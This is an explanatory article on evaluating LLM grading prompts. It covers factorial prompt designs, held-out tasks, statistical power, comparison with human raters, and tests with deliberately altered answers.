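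Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1 then graded new texts with the old and new codebooks. The table shows agreement among the four models (ICC) and their average Kendall's tau with human scores.

| Task | ICC among models, old | ICC among models, new | Tau with people, old | Tau with people, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, complexity | 0.613 | 0.700 | 0.428 | 0.512 |
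| Stories, engagement | 0.883 | 0.810 | 0.303 | 0.380 |
| Student essays | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.421 | 0.491 |
| News summaries, factual consistency | 0.405 | 0.501 | 0.166 | 0.188 |
| News summaries, fluency | 0.352 | 0.395 | 0.142 | 0.192 |
| Translations | 0.633 | 0.672 | 0.347 | 0.368 |
| Chat, correctness | 0.578 | 0.649 | 0.354 | 0.370 |
| Chat, helpfulness | 0.615 | 0.636 | 0.366 | 0.390 |
| Average | 0.580 | 0.621 | 0.316 | 0.361 |

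Agreement with people rose on all eight tasks, and agreement among the models rose on seven and fell on one, story engagement. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the vague codebook had let the models fall back on a shared bias. When the reasoning came from gpt-oss-120b, the average gains were smaller, and agreement among the models fell on three tasks.

The new codebooks may have worked across models because they gave every model more information about the standard, whereas the 58 research-quality prompts only reworded the same information. Corsi and colleagues' results don't fully fit this explanation, since a full rubric also adds information, but its value seemed to depend on the model and the university.

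The figures for agreement with people are averages over four models, so agreement could have fallen for one of them. This version of the ICC ignores constant differences in severity, so some models may still have graded more harshly than others. Each codebook came from human scores for its own task, so the experiment didn't test whether a codebook works on a different task.

Tests on three of the tasks also showed that the most useful improvement depended on what the old codebook lacked. For factual consistency in news summaries, the new score descriptions alone raised tau from 0.166 to 0.185, while the new instructions alone raised it only to 0.168. For the correctness of chat responses, the instructions helped more, raising tau from 0.354 to 0.374, compared with 0.359 for the descriptions.

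### Training in place of a better prompt

A model trained on human scores seems to transfer between topics better than most prompts do. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) trained Gemma 3 on 480 essays about two topics and tested it on 12,100 essays about eight others. The model's quadratic-weighted kappa was between 0.677 and 0.730 on every topic. However, all the essays came from the same type of English test, so only the topic changed.

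Habibullah and colleagues found that training on one exam partly transferred to the other, though their two exams differed more. Training five small models on the computer vision exam reduced their average error on the machine learning exam from 7.95 to 5.36 points, compared with 3.54 after training on the machine learning exam itself. Four of the five improved, but Gemma 4 E4B, the most accurate on the machine learning exam before training, got slightly worse.

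## How to test whether a grading prompt works beyond its original task

Most of the transfer studies compared finished prompts, so they rarely show which part of a prompt helped. To learn whether to ask for a justification, describe the score bands or list criteria, a team has to vary all three separately, on tasks that weren't used to write the prompt. Few teams do even the basic check of comparing the model's grades with human judgement. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of language-processing papers in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a language model as a grader explicitly did this.

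### Eight prompts and two controls

The eight possible combinations of the three parts make up a 2×2×2 factorial design. The same grader scores the same texts with all eight. Suppose these are the correlations with human scores:

| Bands | Criteria | Score-only | Justify-first | Gain from justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.42 | 0.50 | +0.08 |
| No | Yes | 0.48 | 0.54 | +0.06 |
| Yes | No | 0.60 | 0.61 | +0.01 |
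| Yes | Yes | 0.62 | 0.61 | −0.01 |

The main effect of the justification is its average gain over the four rows:

$$\frac{0.08 + 0.06 + 0.01 - 0.01}{4} = 0.035$$

By the same method, the main effect of the bands is 0.125 and that of the criteria is 0.030. The interaction between justification and bands is the average gain without bands minus the average gain with them:

$$\frac{0.08 + 0.06}{2} - \frac{0.01 - 0.01}{2} = 0.07$$

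Asking for a justification adds about 0.07 when the prompt doesn't describe the score bands and nothing when it does. The main effect of 0.035 averages these two cases, so it would mislead almost everyone.

The design is efficient because it uses all eight prompts to estimate each main effect. Interactions are harder to measure. Each is the difference between two gains, and each gain comes from only half the prompts, so the standard error is twice as large. If the smallest main effect a test can detect is 0.05, the smallest interaction it can detect is 0.10.

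Two more prompts help explain any gain from the justification. One asks for the score first and the justification second, which controls for the effect of requesting a justification. The other has the model write irrelevant text before the score, such as a copied passage about gardening as long as a typical justification. If the irrelevant text also raises the correlation from 0.42 to 0.50, the content of the reasons isn't responsible for the gain.

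Each control needs the same bands and criteria as the justify-first prompt it's compared with. Adding both controls to the shortest and longest versions makes twelve prompts in all. If a model reasons before answering, the team should also keep its reasoning setting fixed.

### What to hold out and what to freeze

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It recommends splitting the data into three separate sets: two to five items for experimenting by hand, 70% to 80% of the items for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the final result only. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and the number of items matters more. The guidance calls tuning on the final test data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's abilities.

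The same mistake is easy to make with grading prompts. But dividing the essays on one question into three sets tests only whether the prompt works on more essays about that question. Broader claims require holding out more:

| What is new in the test | What a good result supports |
|---|---|
| Essays on the same question | Grading the rest of this year's essays |
| Questions in the same subject | Reusing the prompt on next year's exam |
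| Subjects or institutions | Sharing the prompt with other schools |
| Grader models | Changing or upgrading the model |
| Human raters | Treating the prompt as fair to a shared standard and not just to one teacher's habits |

The team can freeze the general template and the procedure for filling it in, but not every word, because score bands for physics don't fit history essays. For example, someone who hasn't seen any of the held-out essays could write the bands from the official marking guide in a fixed amount of time. If that person then revises the bands until the scores look right, they have tuned the prompt on the held-out task.

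The settings have to stay fixed too. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) defines a grader as the combination of the model version, chat template, rubric, sampling settings, the program that extracts the verdict, and the software that runs the model, and treats a change to any of these as a new grader.

The team should also write down its main comparison before it starts. There are seven effects to test: three main effects, three two-way interactions and one three-way interaction. Testing each for consistency, agreement and severity makes 21 tests, so about one would look significant at the 5% level even if no part of the prompt did anything. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how sensitive graders are to wording, published 31,194 records of individual calls and its plan for handling multiple comparisons. The plan has a dated history of changes, so other researchers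 can check whether it changed after the results came in.

### The best of 27 equal prompts

Suppose a team tries 27 prompts, as Corsi and colleagues did, and all of them are equally good. Each measured correlation contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The largest of 27 random draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will look better than average by about

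$$2.0 \times 0.02 = 0.04$$

If the prompts really differ, part of this advantage will remain on new essays. With a true standard deviation of 0.02 between prompts and the same amount of noise, the winning prompt will look about 0.057 better than average, and about half of that will be real. Grading the same essays with every prompt reduces the false advantage, because an unusual batch of essays affects all the prompts similarly. If three-quarters of the noise variance is shared, the false advantage in the first example falls from 0.04 to 0.02.

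Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *ReIFE*, tested 15 prompting methods on 25 open models, using four sets of answer pairs with human verdicts. Average accuracy was 65.6% when models explained their reasoning before the verdict and 66.2% when they were asked for the verdict directly. When the researchers picked the best method for each model on each dataset, one small model gained an average of 9.4 points. But they measured the gain on the same pairs they used to pick the method, so part of it is luck. They conclude that weaker models benefit more from elaborate methods, but luck may have contributed to that result too, because an accuracy near 50% is noisier than one near 95%.

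The averages over many models don't have this problem, and they show why a test needs several graders of different ability. The ten weakest models did best when they analysed each answer separately before comparing them. The ten strongest did best when they first wrote their own evaluation questions and a reference answer. Results also varied by dataset, with rank correlations between datasets ranging from 0.63 to 0.94.

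### Why more essays can't replace more tasks

Suppose the team tests its frozen prompt on six held-out tasks. The correlation with human scores rises by an average of 0.05, and the gains have a standard deviation of 0.08 between tasks. The 95% interval for the average gain is

$$0.05 \pm 2.57 \times \frac{0.08}{\sqrt{6}} = 0.05 \pm 0.084$$

or about −0.03 to 0.13. (The multiplier is 2.57, not the usual 1.96, because six tasks give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.) The prompt might be very useful or slightly harmful.

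Grading more essays from the same six tasks barely helps. The spread of 0.08 has two sources: real differences in how well the prompt suits each task, and error from measuring each gain on a limited number of essays. If the real differences have a standard deviation of 0.07 and the error is 0.039 with 200 essays per task, these are the margins of error for different designs:

| Tasks | Essays per task | Total essays | Margin of error |
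|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 200 | 1,200 | ±0.084 |
| 6 | 800 | 4,800 | ±0.076 |
| 6 | Unlimited | Unlimited | ±0.073 |
| 12 | 100 | 1,200 | ±0.057 |
| 24 | 50 | 1,200 | ±0.044 |

With an average gain of 0.05, only the last design would give an interval that excludes zero, and it uses no more essays than the first. The team needs about 22 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a true average gain of 0.05 when the spread is 0.08. Six questions from one exam also provide less evidence than six unrelated tasks, because they share a subject, a group of students and probably a marking style.

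Even if a prompt's average gain is well established, the prompt may not help on the next task. If the true average gain is 0.05 and the true gain varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.07, the prompt will make grading worse on about a quarter of new tasks.

Graders add another source of variation. If the gain varies between tasks, between graders and between particular combinations of the two, the variance of the average over *T* tasks and *G* graders is

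$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{task}}^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{grader}}^2}{G} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{rest}}^2}{TG}$$

Testing more graders does not change the first term. Mixed models, a type of regression, can estimate all these terms together, but no statistical model can make up for having only a few tasks. NIST, the US standards institute, applied mixed models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that they often gave more precise estimates of uncertainty than current methods. *Skewed Score* (2025) uses related Bayesian models to separate the reasons graders disagree, such as a preference for long answers, but all its examples use simulated data.

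### Human agreement as the benchmark

Measuring consistency requires repeated calls on the same essays, even at a temperature of zero. Outputs can still vary because of how a provider batches requests, according to the International Network's guidance. Five runs on a subset of 50 essays per task are probably enough. The team should count these runs as repeated measurements, because counting them as new essays would make the results look far more certain than they are.

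For agreement, at least two people should grade every held-out essay independently, without seeing the model's scores. If two people's scores correlate at 0.70, classical test theory predicts that even a grader with no error at all would correlate with one of them at only

$$\sqrt{0.70} = 0.84$$

because each person's scores contain errors. Compared with the average of three such people, the same perfect grader would reach 0.94. So the team should compare the grader's agreement with one person to one person's agreement with another. A grader that reaches 0.75 has beaten the human figure of 0.70 but is still well short of 0.84.

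McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues (2022), in *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring*, cover a statistic that corrects for human error, the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE). Suppose one person's scores have a variance of 100, of which 30 is error, and the grader's mean squared difference from that person is 50. If the two sets of errors are independent, 30 of the 50 comes from the person and only 20 from the grader. The variance of the true scores is 70, so

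$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{20}{70} = 0.71$$

Without the correction, the result would be 1 − 50/100 = 0.50.

A research memorandum from the American testing organisation ETS gives three rules of thumb for these comparisons: a quadratic-weighted kappa or correlation with human scores of at least 0.70, a drop of less than 0.10 from the agreement between two human graders, and a difference in mean scores of less than 0.15 standard deviations. A grader with a kappa of 0.72 passes the first test but fails the second if two people reach 0.85. The grader in the opening section that had a perfect correlation but scored 20 points too high would fail the third.

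High correlations can hide failures in practice too. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) had 54 models assess the accuracy of 1,994 answers that three people had also rated. Thirty-six models reached a correlation of 0.80 with the human average, but only 27 of them also met the study's standard for Cohen's kappa, which was based on an average human–human kappa of 0.801. That standard is shaky because the study estimated normal human variation from three raters, who form only three pairs.

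The team should report severity separately for each task, because opposite errors on two tasks would cancel out in the average.

Human scoring is the main expense in such a test. Running twelve prompts on four graders, across six tasks of 200 essays each, takes 57,600 calls, and four more runs on 50 essays per task take another 57,600. Two human scores per essay add up to 2,400 scores. At the prices in RAND's comparison, the human scores would cost about $15,000 and the calls about $500, though long justifications would make the calls more expensive. Spreading the same 1,200 essays over more tasks leaves the cost of human scoring roughly unchanged, but someone has to write more bands.

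### Answers with known faults

The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* notes that agreement statistics can't establish the amount or type of inaccuracy in scores. Two people who both reward long essays will agree with each other, and with a grader that does the same. Testing the grader on altered answers can reveal such faults because the team knows in advance how the score should change.

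| Change to an answer | Expected change in score |
|---|---|
| Plant an error, such as a wrong unit | Falls by the amount in the marking guide |
| Pad it with sentences that add nothing | None |
| Rephrase it, or change only the layout | None |
| Meet one more of the listed requirements | Rises |

Dev, Sloan and colleagues (*Judge Reliability Harness*, 2026) present a free tool from RAND that generates tests like these. They tried it on four graders, using ten school essays per test. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected score to only 40% of the paraphrased essays, but with ten essays the 95% interval runs from 12% to 74%. Because the test counted matches with the expected score, a grader that had misjudged the original essay could fail even if the paraphrase didn't change its score. It's better to compare the altered essay's score with the grader's own average score for the original.

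A small set of tests is especially weak evidence when the grader passes all of them. If a grader passes ten out of ten, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, using a one-sided 95% limit. If it passes 102 out of 102, the limit is 2.9%.

Usami and colleagues used 102 such tests to check whether graders invent differences. They gave two Qwen graders two identical answers and asked which was better. Neither grader ever chose one, with either a neutral or a strict prompt. But when one answer was better, the strict prompt lowered the share of correct choices from 82% to 59% for one grader and from 87% to 79% for the other. A grader that declares every pair a tie would pass the first test, and a grader that gives every essay 70 will never reward padding, so the tests have to include changes that should move the score as well as changes that shouldn't.

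Results also need to be reported separately for different types of text. In a larger test by Usami and colleagues, one grader met both of their overall thresholds with the strict prompt but picked the better answer in only 58 of 154 pairs that tested precise instructions. In another test, Llama 3.1 8B never preferred one of two identical ordinary answers, but it did so in all 80 cases where both answers were blank. Exams produce blank answers too, and a combined failure rate of 67% would hide the difference between the two cases.

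Poorly made tests can be too easy. For example, if every planted error also shortens the answer, a program that only counts words will pass. *JudgeSense* therefore publishes the scores of simple rules that would succeed if its tests had such flaws. People should also check the altered texts. In Dev, Sloan and colleagues' tests, reviewers accepted the altered essays unchanged but had to edit 14 of 16 transcripts of AI agents that were supposed to contain violations. The team shouldn't choose its prompt on artificial examples alone, since RAND's optimised prompts did badly on real ones.

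### Screening graders without human scores

A team can reject some model graders before paying people to grade. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) screened five models this way for a system that coaches dental hygiene students. The models scored 1,200 coaching responses on seven qualities, and the researchers looked for missing scores, scores off the scale and scores that never varied. Qwen3.8-27B chose a score between the permitted levels 8% of the time. In four of the six sets of responses, GPT-6.1 Sol gave every response full marks for following instructions.

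Thirty-five faulty responses provided an unplanned test. They had run on until they hit the length limit, nearly all with repeated, unrelated or invented text, and a reader wouldn't need dental expertise to see that something was wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol rated them slightly more complete than the normal responses from the same models (0.807 versus 0.781), and Granite-4.2-30B rated them almost as relevant (0.979 versus 0.992).

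It's much harder to show that a grader is good. DeShong and colleagues compared three graders that ran on local computers with two commercial ones. They kept a local grader for a given quality if its agreement with the commercial pair was "not distinguishable" from the pair's agreement with each other. Qwen3.8-27B passed for relevance because the interval for its difference in correlation, −0.28 to +0.06, included zero, although a drop of 0.28 would be serious. As the researchers acknowledge, failing to detect a difference is not evidence of equivalence, and a smaller sample would make passing even easier. To show equivalence, a team has to choose the largest acceptable difference in advance, such as 0.05, and require the whole interval to lie within that distance of zero.

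Agreement among graders can't reveal a mistake they all make, or show whether a lone dissenter is right. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 39 responses for invented claims when no other grader did, and only an expert could tell whether those flags were correct. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's exam-marking task, the graders under test helped define the right verdicts. For 553 of 600 answers, the researchers accepted the verdict that at least 90% of the 60 model and prompt combinations gave. This is fairly safe when the prompt supplies the correct answer, but it would be much riskier for essays.

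A team without human scores can measure consistency, differences in severity between graders, and responses to planted errors. The team can't tell whether scores are too high by human standards, or whether the grader weighs style against argument as teachers do. DeShong and colleagues have planned, but not carried out, a final stage in which experts grade independently and their agreement with each other serves as the benchmark.

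### Results that would count against the prompt

Before the test, the team should decide on the smallest gain worth having. If that is 0.02 in correlation, the interval for the average gain on held-out tasks leads to different decisions:

| 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|
| 0.03 to 0.09 | Adopt the prompt, if it passes the other checks |
| −0.01 to 0.01 | Reject it, because any gain is too small to matter |
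| −0.08 to −0.03 | Reject it, because it makes agreement worse |
| −0.03 to 0.13 | Test more tasks before deciding |

The six tasks above gave the result in the last row. That result doesn't count against the prompt, but a team that has spent weeks on a prompt may be tempted to read it as a success.

A prompt that brings a clear average gain can still fail in other ways. If the model grades just as accurately when it gives the score first, accuracy is no reason to wait for the justification, though students may still want feedback. If planted errors no longer lower the score, or padding raises it, the prompt may have improved the correlation by rewarding something that tends to accompany good work. If how harshly the model grades changes unpredictably between tasks, each new task will need its own sample of human grades to correct for it.

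Better consistency alone shouldn't save a prompt that fails on agreement.
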